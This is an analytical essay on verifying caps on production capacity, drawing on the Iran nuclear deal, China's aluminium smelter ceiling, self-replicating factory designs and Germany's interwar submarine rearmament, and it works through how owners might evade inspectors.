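The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran worked backwards from a response time in much the same way. They used "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. American officials took that amount to be about 25 kilograms, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). The agreement allowed Iran no weapons-grade uranium, so in the formula's terms the cap was zero and the tolerable excess was just under 25 kilograms.

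The White House's *JCPOA What You Need to Know* put breakout time at two to three months before the agreement (the JCPOA) and at least a year during its first decade. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, points out that the agreement "does not explicitly mandate" the one-year minimum. The agreement's limits on equipment and material were meant to produce it.

In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association. The rest, nearly half, were latent capacity. The agreement cut the number enriching to 5,060. If breakout time varies inversely with the number of machines, and if all the installed ones would have taken part, that cut alone would have lengthened breakout time from two or three months to roughly eight to twelve.

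Iran also had to reduce its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, with enrichment of no more than 3.67 percent. This is far below weapons grade, but enriching uranium to this level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a large stock is like a warehouse of half-finished pumps. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculates that a breakout in four weeks would require 13 times the permitted enrichment capacity if the stock were held at 300 kilograms.

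The agreement limited the building of new centrifuges as well. Under *Annex I*, the technical annex published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran had to replace broken centrifuges with ones from storage. It could make more of the permitted model only if the stored reserve fell to 500, and then no faster than machines were failing. Inspectors would count every rotor tube, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and continuously monitor the equipment used to make them. This monitoring was to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on centrifuges, so it would have given some warning of a build-up after that limit ended.

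The one-year estimate covered only Iran's declared plants, so it held only if inspectors would find any secret ones. It also left out the time needed to turn uranium into a weapon, which made it cautious in that respect. The estimated time was due to shrink, however. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long Term Enrichment Plan* (2016) says Iran planned to expand centrifuge manufacturing after eight years and increase the number of centrifuges in years 11 to 13.

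The agreement broke down before then. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in July 2019 and ended the required monitoring in February 2021, according to the policy site Legis1. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put breakout time at "probably less than one week". American officials had estimated that even a return to the original limits would give less than a year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges, and a limit on machines can't undo that experience.

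Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In September 2025, earlier UN Security Council restrictions came back into force. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), but Iran has not let inspectors verify that it has done so. A new war began in February 2026, and a preliminary deal in June left the nuclear programme to later talks, as Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports.

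By mid-November those talks had stalled. Inspectors could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections, had said in October that there was no sign of Iran trying to rebuild the damaged plants. But without access, nobody can calculate a breakout time with much confidence.

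The collapse is weak evidence against the method of calculation, since the United States left while the limits were in place. But it shows how much a designer relies on the parties staying in the agreement, because a year of warning is useful only if someone is still watching and willing to act.

### China's ceiling on aluminium smelters

China caps the capacity of its aluminium smelters and sets no separate cap on their output. Earlier attempts to curb the industry had little effect. According to AlCircle's *Special review for National Day*, the government issued its first document against overcapacity in 2003 but enforced it weakly, and output rose from 4.4 million tonnes in 2002 to 17.8 million in 2010.

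In 2017 the government set a ceiling of 45 million tonnes a year. According to an industry official quoted by Reuters (2026), it had halted more than 11 million tonnes of illegal or non-compliant capacity by the end of that year. Since then, a company that wants to build a smelter on a new site has had to close an old one of equal capacity.

*铝产业高质量发展实施方案（2025—2027年）*, the Chinese government's plan for the aluminium industry from 2025 to 2027, keeps the capacity ceiling and adds conditions. A replacement smelter may use no more than 13,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, and the most polluted regions may not add capacity. The plan also encourages large, modern smelting cells.

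Old and new capacity can overlap temporarily during a replacement. Argus reported that a company planned to start up a new smelter in Xinjiang in December 2027 and demolish its old one in Henan the same month. Both smelters would exist for a while, and a controller allowed to replace equipment on a similar schedule could run the old and new equipment at once. The EU's fishing rule avoids this by requiring the old vessel's capacity to leave the fleet before the new vessel's capacity enters.

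Output slightly exceeded the ceiling in 2025, when it reached 45.02 million tonnes according to Világgazdaság's *Ellentétes trendek Kínában* (2026). Official figures for January to October 2026 show 38.85 million tonnes, 3.5 percent more than a year earlier, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国今年原铝产量有望超4600万吨 创历史新高* (2026) reports that full-year output should exceed 46 million tonnes.

The International Aluminium Institute, an industry body, put production for the same ten months at only 37.7 million tonnes, according to the Russian trade journal Металлургический бюллетень's *IAI* (2026). At that rate, China would produce about 45.3 million tonnes over the year and exceed its ceiling by about 0.3 million. The official figures point to a breach of more than a million tonnes, so an outsider could not be sure how large the breach is.

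Better operation explains much of the extra output. Reuters cites the consultancy AZ Global, which estimates that smelters ran at 99.7 percent of an effective capacity of 45.26 million tonnes in August. Shanghai Metals Market puts installed capacity at 46.29 million tonnes in *September Liquid Aluminum Ratio Missed Expectations; Slight Decline Expected in October* (2026). New smelters with the same official capacity as the old ones can often produce more in practice. If the pump plant replaced 150 machines with new ones that were also rated at 10 pumps but could make 12, its capacity would rise from 1,500 to 1,800. To keep capacity at 1,500, the replacement rule would have to require the plant to retire six old machines for every five new ones.

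The ceiling does appear to constrain Chinese producers. Aluminium prices are high and materials are cheap, so they want to expand, and they are doing so abroad. Reuters describes a new smelter in Indonesia with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes a year and plans for 2.4 million tonnes in Kazakhstan. The first stage of a smelter in Angola uses equipment shipped from China, probably from a plant that closed to make room for a new one.

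This doesn't defeat the ceiling's original purpose, which had much to do with the strain on China's power system, and the government's plan encourages investment overseas. But a cap meant to prevent a surge would fail if it ignored equipment overseas, because a controller that moved 50 machines to another country would still have them. The model definition therefore counts equipment at every site.

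China's smelters have a capacity cap but no output cap. Their owners run them at almost full capacity, so there is very little latent capacity and output can't jump. If outsiders could accept 1,500 pumps a month indefinitely, limiting the plant to 150 machines would be enough, and nobody would need to check deliveries. An output cap becomes useful when outsiders want ordinary production to stay well below the capacity the plant needs for breakdowns and busy seasons.

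The drawback of having no reserve capacity became clear in 2026, when the Iran war cut aluminium production in the Gulf. Based on figures in The Free Press Journal's *Global Aluminium Production Hits 6.25 Million Tonnes In October* (2026), Gulf smelters made about 170,000 tonnes less in October than a year earlier, while Chinese smelters made about 110,000 tonnes more. China made up for much of the loss but had almost no room to produce more.

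### What to do with surplus machines

Under the model definition, the pump plant's 270 machines have a capacity of 3,240 pumps a month. A limit of 1,500 pumps a month allows 125 machines, so the owner has to remove the other 145 from the count. The owner would probably start by scrapping the 40 half-built machines and making the 30 valve machines unable to switch to pumps. That leaves 75 finished pump machines to seal, convert or dismantle.

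Sealing is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* reports that Iran put about 10,000 older centrifuges and 1,000 more advanced ones from the Natanz plant alone into monitored storage. The annex also required Iran to remove the associated pipework and electrical equipment, which would have slowed reinstallation. It went further in a few places, requiring Iran to inject resin into the pipes of one group of centrifuges and fill the openings of a reactor vessel with concrete.

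The formula can give partial credit for sealing if a broken seal alerts outsiders immediately. With a three-month response time, a sealed machine that takes one month to restore can make pumps for only two months, so it counts as two-thirds of a machine. One that takes three months or more to restore counts as zero. The credit disappears if inspectors lose access, as they did in Iran.

Conversion preserves more of the equipment's value. Iran agreed to turn its underground enrichment plant at Fordow into a research centre, keeping up to 1,044 centrifuges there but no uranium for 15 years. Some of the centrifuges were to make isotopes for other uses and the rest were to stand idle. Because so much of the machinery stayed in place, the conversion was easy to undo, and Iran later resumed enriching uranium there. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a stricter test, which requires that a converted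 plant be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant. A general-purpose machine that could go back to making pumps after two weeks of retooling would fail that test.

China's 2024 action plan for smelters, *电解铝行业节能降碳专项行动计划*, requires owners to remove the power equipment from retired capacity, seal the cells and dismantle them by a deadline. Dismantling is more permanent than sealing, but the parts can be reassembled elsewhere, as happened with the Angolan smelter. To make sure the capacity is gone, an inspector should watch the essential parts being destroyed.

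Even scrapping machines offers limited protection when a plant can build its own. If the plant used all 125 remaining pump machines to build replacements, it could replace the missing 75 in less than three months.

| Treatment of the 75 machines | Time to restore them | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Seal them in place | Days | Broken seals |
| Convert them to valves | About two weeks | Valve deliveries stop |
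| Scrap them but keep the spindles | Under three months | Pump deliveries stop |
| Scrap them and destroy the spindles | At least six months | Orders for new spindles |

The last row holds only while the plant has to order its spindles from an outside supplier and wait six months for them.

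## Small systems that can grow into large factories

Suppose the owner of the pump plant removes 144 of the 145 surplus machines as agreed but hides the last one from inspectors in a shed. The hidden machine builds copies of itself, which help build more. If their number grows by 20 percent a month, as it did when the spare machines worked together, the shed will hold 100 machines in about 25 months.

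A cap on the plant's size would probably not catch this early. One extra machine is less than 1 percent of a 125-machine limit, whether the limit is measured in machines or in tonnes. Its materials are worth as much as 6 pumps, which the plant makes in a few hours. After a year the shed would hold only nine machines. An inspector who can estimate the plant's scrap to within 3 tonnes of steel a month, as in the earlier example, would not see a clear discrepancy in the plant's purchases until about the fifteenth month. Ten months later, the shed would hold 100 machines.

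Counting machines more strictly gains less time than one might expect. If the machines double in number every 3.8 months, an owner who could hide ten would have 100 in about 13 months. An inspector thorough enough to cut the hidden number from ten to one would delay that by about a year, and halving the hidden number would delay it by only 3.8 months.

The hidden machine is a seed, the smallest set of machines, parts and instructions from which a larger factory can grow. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) similarly defines "seed mass" as the least mass of a factory that can make everything it needs for growth. Most work on seeds concerns space, where designers want a small seed because every tonne is expensive to launch. Someone hiding a seed on Earth would also want it to be small.

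### Closure and vitamins

The pump machine is a convenient seed if it can build all of itself from steel. But real machines contain parts they can't make. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by number, that it can make. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins".

A plant with high closure can still depend completely on parts it can't make. If a one-tonne pump machine needs a 10-kilogram spindle that the plant can't make, the plant's closure is 99 percent by mass, but it can't finish any machines without spindles from outside.

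The need for vitamins also grows with the factory. Suppose a 100-tonne factory doubles in mass every year and imports whatever it can't make.

| Closure by mass | Imports in year 1, tonnes | Imports in year 10, tonnes | Year in which total imports pass 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5,120 | 4 |
| 95% | 5 | 2,560 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 512 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 51 | 10 |

Imports keep growing unless closure is complete, and even at 99.9 percent closure they eventually outweigh the factory that the controller started with. Raising closure from 90 to 99.9 percent cuts imports a hundredfold but delays that point by only six years.

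A fixed supply of vitamins would allow only a fixed amount of growth, as with the bought-in motors in the earlier example. At 95 percent closure, 5 tonnes of vitamins a year would be enough for 100 tonnes of new machinery a year.

But some vitamins are light enough to smuggle. If each one-tonne machine needed only a 10-gram chip from outside, closure would be 99.999 percent by mass, and a suitcase holding 10 kilograms of chips would supply 1,000 machines.

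### NASA's lunar factory

The best-known seed design comes from a 1980 summer study sponsored by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education. The study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describe a 100-tonne seed that would land on the Moon and grow into a factory using only lunar materials.

The study's engineering section, *Feasibility*, gives an estimated mass for each part of the seed. Robots would dig up lunar soil and melt some of it into paving. Chemical plants would extract the useful elements, and other machines would shape and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells. The estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, so 100 tonnes is a plausible but very rough figure.

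The team chose 100 tonnes for several reasons. Four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon. Some equipment was also close to its minimum practical size, such as the acid plant for processing soil, which could not usefully weigh less than about a tonne. Earlier designs ranged from 15 tonnes for a partly self-copying lunar factory to 433 tonnes for an interstellar probe, and NASA's administrator had already used the figure of 100 in public. This makes 100 tonnes a reasonable trial value, though the team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient set of machines.

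After a year of unpacking, the seed would make 100 tonnes of machinery like its own each working year. The study allows two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the lunar night. It gives two growth schedules, one in which each factory builds a copy of itself and a faster one in which all the factories pool their work.

| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each copies itself, tonnes a year | Output if all pool their work, tonnes a year |
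|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,638,400 | 183,542,600 |

The study's claim that output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years" refers to working years on the pooled schedule. On the slower schedule, reaching that output would take nearly 30 calendar years.

The pooled schedule rests on a simple sum. One factory takes a year to build a second, two take half a year to build a third, three take a third of a year to build a fourth, and so on:

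time = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

This calculation seems to leave out the year of unpacking, so the pooled figures are probably about a working year too early. With five months instead of a year, the same calculation gives 26 months for one pump machine to become 100, which is close to the estimate for the shed.

The study suggests that the factory should make no goods until it has grown large enough to meet demand, so its recorded output would at first be zero, like that of Hall's molecular robots.

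### How the study estimated closure

The NASA team estimated closure one chemical element at a time. For each element, they asked how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to make a kilogram of machinery:

soil needed = element's share of the machinery ÷ (element's share of the soil × share extracted)

They assumed that the factory could extract 93 percent of each element in the soil. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil they considered, so a kilogram of machinery that was half iron would require about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14 parts per million. If 1 percent of the machinery were copper, each kilogram of machinery would require about 750 kilograms of soil.

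If the factory processed only 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, it would get about 2 percent of the copper it needed, but its closure could still be about 99 percent by mass. *Feasibility* reports that between 2 and 14 kilograms gave more than 90 percent closure for each of three lists of materials. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar factory's own list of 18 elements and 2,984 kilograms for a list of 84 elements based on American industry.

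The calculation shows whether the factory could get the right elements, which is much easier than making the right parts. Having enough silicon does not mean a factory can make a computer chip. For parts, the study took its estimate of 90 to 96 percent closure from earlier work on space factories that did not copy themselves. The imported parts, or vitamins, might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the same results, but their conference paper reports on the same summer study, so it is not an independent check.

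Making more kinds of part in the factory requires more machines, which have parts of their own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the machines needed to make them add 500 new kinds, and the machines needed for those add another 250. If each round adds half as many as the last, the total settles at 2,000 kinds. If each round added as many as the one before, the list would never end and the factory could never reach full closure. The factory must also make enough of each part quickly enough to keep up with its own growth.

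The team concluded that it might be cheaper to send the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth, but the table of imports suggests that this might not stay cheap as the factory grew. On the slower schedule, a factory that imported 5 percent of its machinery would need 2,560 tonnes of imports a year by the tenth working year, more than 25 times the mass of the original seed.

### A seed that improves as it grows

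*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines too limited to copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one. The aim is to avoid both a heavy seed and permanent imports.

The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and has eight 3D printers, five small excavators, three humanoid robots, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker and some power equipment. The second generation would be worse because it would have to use poor alloys made from lunar soil, so its machines would weigh two and a half times as much as those from Earth.

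Later generations would make better materials and more of their own electronics.

| Generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 6 | 100% |

Reaching full closure would take about 20 years and between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. By then, the Moon would have 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots in the slower version, and could have 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots in the faster one. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass of imported electronics would grow exponentially along with the rest of the industry.

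The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues entered into a spreadsheet. The model calculates what would happen if engineers met those targets, not whether they would meet them. Its results also depend heavily on other assumptions. The main scenarios use printers that make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while the commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speeds, each generation might take up to ten years to build the next. Cutting the share of time with enough sunlight from 70 to 40 percent reduced the industry's growth more than tenfold.

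Even so, a rule against machines that copy themselves would not apply to any generation of this system, although the system as a whole could grow as fast as a self-replicating machine. Metzger and colleagues point out that it "might never become a 'self-replicator'", even after full closure, because each generation can build something more advanced than itself. The work would also be spread over several sites, with perhaps a single laboratory making chips for all of them.

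Harmless machines can also count as self-reproducing. The NASA team considered a robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. It would in a sense reproduce, but only because someone else had done nearly all the work. Shubov offers a more useful test, by which a factory has doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled, whether or not it has copied itself exactly. A regulator who measured those three quantities could ignore how closely the new equipment resembled the old.

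### Finding the smallest seed

Watching for seeds requires knowing which sets of machines qualify. Generation theory, which the engineer Pierre Kabamba developed to study self-reproducing systems, offers a way to work this out. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) gives a version of the theory that covers any finite set of machines.

Gitik starts with a list of machines, a list of resources, and a function that specifies which machines each combination can produce. She then draws a graph with a point for every possible set of machines. An arrow runs from one set to another if the first can produce the second with the resources available, and a label on the arrow gives the amount of whatever is being measured, such as time or energy, that this requires. A seed is any set from which the arrows lead to the complete factory. To find the best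 seed, one adds up the amounts along each path and compares the totals.

A factory with four kinds of machine is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a furnace weighs 5 tonnes, a lathe 2 tonnes, a robot arm 1 tonne and a circuit printer half a tonne. The machines can build one another as follows:

- a lathe and an arm can build a furnace in 4 months
- a furnace and an arm can build a lathe in 2 months
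- a furnace, a lathe and an arm can build a circuit printer in 6 months
- a lathe and a circuit printer can build an arm in 8 months

There are 16 possible sets, counting the empty one. No single machine can build anything, so the smallest seeds are pairs.

| Starting pair | Mass, tonnes | Path to the complete factory | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe and circuit printer | 2.5 | Build an arm, then a furnace | 12 |
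| Lathe and arm | 3 | Build a furnace, then a circuit printer | 10 |
| Furnace and arm | 6 | Build a lathe, then a circuit printer | 8 |
| Arm and circuit printer | 1.5 | None | Never |
| Furnace and circuit printer | 5.5 | None | Never |
| Furnace and lathe | 7 | None | Never |

The heaviest pair, a furnace and lathe, can't grow, while a pair weighing 2.5 tonnes can become the complete factory within a year. A cap of 5 tonnes would therefore forbid the harmless furnace and lathe and permit two of the three seeds. The lightest seed is the slowest, so the best one depends on what the controller wants.

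An inspector could do better by tracking robot arms and circuit printers. These are the two lightest machines, but every seed in the table includes at least one of them, so someone with only furnaces and lathes could not start growing a factory.

The graph can also represent a vitamin. If each arm needed an imported chip and none were available, the last of the four building rules would no longer apply. A lathe and an arm could still grow into one complete factory, but that factory could not build a second arm, so it could not copy itself.

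Applying the method to a real factory would be much harder, because each additional kind of machine doubles the number of sets, and forty kinds would give more than a trillion. An inspector could probably still get a useful answer by grouping similar machines. But the method also assumes that someone already knows what every combination can build, so the inspector's diagram would be missing arrows if a controller found a new way to make arms.

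### Robot factories in 2026

In September 2026, two Chinese companies opened production lines that journalists described as factories where robots make robots. Neither line is close to being a seed that could grow into a large factory.

Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou began production on 12 September. The plant's design targets are to make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and to finish one every ten minutes, but actual production may be lower, according to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*.

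The two figures imply very different capacities. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant would need only about 32 hours a week to make 10,000 in a year. Running day and night at that pace, it would make more than 52,000. Limits on supplies or testing might well prevent this, but an inspector who took the annual figure as the plant's maximum could underestimate a surge by a factor of five.

Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* reports that UBTECH's own robots load and unload pallets, carry materials and supply the production line. Sözcü reports that human workers and special-purpose machines still do much of the precision assembly. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* describes robot arms helping workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each robot. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its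 robots do.

The plant gets most of its parts from elsewhere. China's supplier network can provide the batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors. A UBTECH vice-president, Pang Jianxin, has said that mass production is inseparable from that supply chain. The plant has not completed even the first phase of NASA's proposed development programme. In that phase, a robot would assemble a working copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would then do the same.

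XPeng, an electric-car maker, launched its humanoid robot production line in Guangzhou on 8 September. The company says more than 80 percent of the line's core manufacturing processes are automated (Xinhua, *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that mass production has since slipped to January 2027 and that the line should eventually finish a robot every two and a half minutes. The first robots will greet customers, guide visitors and carry out inspections at the company's own sites.

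XPeng's 80 percent figure measures automation, not closure. A company could assemble robots without workers and still buy every motor and bearing. According to Business Today's *Forget car factories*, each XPeng robot uses three chips that the company describes as its own, but a company can design a chip without owning the plant that makes it.

Robots have also long helped to make other robots. Freitas and Zachary describe a plant announced in 1980 by the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc, in which robots would build other robots, supervised by a staff of 100. An inspector who treated every such plant as the seed of a larger factory would have raised false alarms for decades.

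However, closure depends on which plants one counts as part of the system. The Liuzhou plant makes few of its own parts, but Chinese industry as a whole makes most of the parts for humanoid robots and much of the machinery that produces them. A controller that owned the motor, bearing and chip plants as well as the assembly line would have far higher closure than any one of its factories. An inspector should therefore assess everything that a controller directs, as the model definition of capacity requires.

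Nobody has yet demonstrated full closure in an automated factory. Shubov wrote in 2021 that no self-replicating factory existed and that building one might take a very long time. The plants in Liuzhou and Guangzhou don't achieve full closure either, but they make general-purpose robots cheaper and more plentiful. A future seed might use such robots for the assembly work that people do now.

### What to limit instead of size

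A limit on closure would require a plant to keep buying certain parts from outside. It should name the parts instead of setting a percentage, because a plant that needs only a 10-gram chip for each machine is already at 99.999 percent. At the pump plant, the rule might forbid the controller to make spindles or the machines that produce them. An inspector would then have to watch for attempts to replace the spindle with something simpler. ("Building limits on growth into machines and controllers" examines withheld parts as a safeguard.)

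A limit on the growth rate works at any size. If the machines in the shed could increase by only 2 percent a month, they would take more than 19 years to reach 100. In a hidden shed, though, the limit could be enforced only through the machines themselves or their supplies. At a declared plant, inspectors can check the rate by comparing successive counts. A plant that keeps growing by 20 percent a month deserves attention even if it has only ten machines.

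The third option is to track only the items that complete a seed, such as the arms and circuit printers in the four-machine factory. This is easier for owners to accept because most of their equipment goes untracked. But an owner who already has everything else could complete a seed with one unrecorded arm. The limit on such items must therefore be close to exact, while a limit on furnaces could be off by several machines and still work.

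All three need a definition of a seed that does not depend on exact copying. One possibility is:

*A set of equipment is a seed if, using materials and parts that its controller can obtain without outsiders noticing, it could double its own capacity to build machines within two years.*

The hidden pump machine can copy itself in five months, so it would count if its owner could get spindles secretly. The lunar industry that Metzger and colleagues describe would count once it could make its own chips, even if no generation resembled the last. The robot with the fuse would count only if its owner had a secret supply of nearly finished robots. On present evidence, the Liuzhou plant would not count, because its robots mostly move materials and nobody has shown that they could build a second production line.

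The two-year period is a compromise. A single machine that took longer than two years to double would need more than 13 years to become 100 machines, which should give inspectors several chances to find it. A longer period would cover slower seeds, but also many ordinary machine shops, which can make a good part of their own equipment given enough time and skilled staff.

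## Stored designs, know-how and kept parts

An owner who has no hidden seed and stays within the machine cap may still be able to add machines quickly. After scrapping a workshop, the owner can keep its tested designs, machine-control programs, supplier contracts and a few crates of parts that are slow to obtain. None of these can manufacture anything on its own, so an inspector who counts machines will find nothing wrong.

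### Rebuild time

Rebuild time is the time from a controller's decision to add machines until those machines can reliably make the capped good. It covers design, tooling, parts, assembly and testing.

In one version of the pump plant, the 125 machines can make only pumps. The owner has scrapped the workshop that built the machines and would have to hire contractors to make the parts for another 125. If the owner had kept nothing from the workshop, it would take five months to work out how to make the machines. The contractors would need three months to make moulds and jigs. The parts would take six months, because the precision spindles take that long to arrive. Assembly and testing would take two months each, since nobody would have practised either.

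The table compares this with two owners who prepared. One kept tested designs and programs, along with contracts that commit suppliers to start at once. The other also kept 125 spindles. The last row assumes that outsiders stop the work 12 months after it starts.

| Stage | Nothing kept, months | Designs, programs and contracts kept, months | Spindles kept as well, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 0 | 0 |
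| Tooling | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Parts | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Assembly | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rebuild time | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pumps from the new machines before outsiders stop them | 0 | 4,500 | 12,000 |

Each of the three plants has 125 working machines and can make 1,500 pumps a month, so a cap on machines treats them alike. But the best-prepared owner could make 12,000 extra pumps, equal to a year of permitted deliveries, before anyone intervened.

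A designer can allow for this by extending the earlier rule for sealed machines to machines that don't exist yet. With a 12-month response time, a machine that takes four months to build can make pumps for the remaining eight, so it counts as two-thirds of a machine. An owner who wanted to keep 30 spare spindles and the designs to go with them would have to run 20 fewer machines.

Inspectors also need to visit more often if the rebuild time is short. Suppose they need three months to stop the work after seeing it. The owner who kept nothing spends the first five months on design, when there is nothing to see on the factory floor, and then 13 months on visible work, so a visit every ten months would be enough. The owner with a four-month rebuild time could start the day after a visit, so inspectors would have to come every month.

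Keeping designs and parts is also cheaper than keeping machines. In the earlier calculation, building a spare machine was worthwhile only if the cap had more than a 5 percent chance of lapsing. Suppose a spindle costs as much as one pump, and storing it brings a machine into use five months sooner. At 12 pumps a month, those five months are worth 60 pumps, so storing the spindle is worthwhile if the chance of a lapse is above about 2 percent. A design file costs almost nothing to keep, so a controller has reason to keep it however unlikely a lapse is.

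Tooling is bulkier than stored designs. RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether the US Air Force should keep the special tooling for its C-17 transport aircraft. Keeping the tooling would make restarting production cheaper, but storage can be expensive and may not be worthwhile if a restart is unlikely.

A finished design doesn't guarantee a short rebuild time. According to *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026), the United States takes months to put Tomahawk missiles on contract and years to produce them, although the design has long been complete. Signing contracts in advance would remove only the contracting delay.

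### The German submarine programme

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to develop, build or operate submarines. In 1922 German shipyards founded a design office, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), which soon moved to The Hague. The German navy helped fund it to preserve German engineers' submarine skills. Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939*, an annotated list of contents for an official history, dates the first preparations to 1920 and lists projects for countries including Japan, Turkey and Finland, as well as crew training in Spain and Finland.

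Foreign shipyards built boats from some of the designs. A yard in Turku, Finland, began building one of about 250 tons in March 1931 and launched it in May 1933. According to a 1939 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, observers suspected that the Finnish and Spanish boats were "pattern boats", meant to test new types at sea and to find out how quickly German yards could assemble copies. Sales to other countries helped pay for the work, according to War History Online's *Secret submarine development*.

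The Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *Kriegsmarine U-boats between 1935 and 01 September 1939* gives dates for the final stage. At the end of 1933, Germany decided to build a hall at a Kiel shipyard to hide submarine construction. The yard laid the keels of the first six boats on 11 February 1935. On 18 June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany up to 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage. The first boat, U-1, entered service on 29 June.

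The eleven days between the agreement and U-1's entry into service understate the rebuild time, because assembly had begun four months before the agreement. The yard took about four and a half months from laying the keel to putting the boat into service, and even that excludes work done in advance. *Reichsmarine (Navy) Rearmament* reports that Kiel had assembly lines for six submarines at a time and that the navy had stored parts for 12. Uboataces' *German U-Boat* also gives 12 and says that the parts were in Kiel by January 1935. Both are secondary accounts, and Uboataces is a hobby website. Scherff's list confirms "preparation for rapid assembly" but gives no number of boats.

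The political decision seems to have been the main thing missing by then. Erich Raeder, the navy's chief, recorded in a note of a 1934 conversation that Hitler would tell him when to begin assembly. Prosecutors read out the note at the Nuremberg trial (transcript published by PHDN, 1945).

The Finnish boat gives a rough idea of how much time the preparations saved. It had the same length and displacement as U-1, but the Turku yard took 26 months from keel to launch, while Kiel took four. A prototype normally takes longer than a copy, and the Kiel figure excludes the time spent making parts beforehand. The difference therefore reflects both the tested design and the stored parts, and their effects can't be separated.

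Germany also began with boats that were quick to build. In April 1935 a British naval correspondent, quoted in another report in Papers Past, said that 250-ton submarines took five months to build and larger types took 18 months. Stored parts for 12 boats could speed up only the first 12. Germany had 57 submarines by September 1939, little more than one for each month since U-1. The naval agreement and the priority given to large surface ships partly explain this slow growth, but NavWeaps also mentions limited shipyard capacity and a shortage of specialists. An automated plant with enough machines might not run short of specialists.

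The German navy also used kept parts to get round a count of finished weapons. The treaty limited the number of torpedo-carrying boats, and in 1932 the navy was about to receive fast motorboats that it did not want counted. Raeder ordered the navy to store their torpedo tubes in an arsenal, ready for immediate fitting, and to cover the gaps on deck with removable metal sheets. Only one boat at a time would carry tubes, for trials. The transcript published by PHDN includes a copy of the order. The equivalent at the pump plant would be to keep machines without spindles and store the spindles in another building.

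Foreign governments had few ways to discover all this. The Allied inspectors left in early 1927. According to *Reichsmarine (Navy) Rearmament*, a scandal later that year exposed some of the navy's secret projects and forced it to cut back, but with the inspectors gone, it could move much of the illegal work from abroad back to Germany. Oversight within Germany weakened too. After 1933, the navy no longer had to involve the body that had inspected its secret spending, according to *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history published by the naval command.

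The case is good evidence that an organisation can obey a ban on finished products for years while shortening the time needed to make them. It is weaker evidence about a ban that inspectors enforce, because there were no inspectors for the last eight years.

### Skill that documents do not carry

Keeping the drawings may not be enough to preserve the ability to make something. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but equations and diagrams don't contain. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

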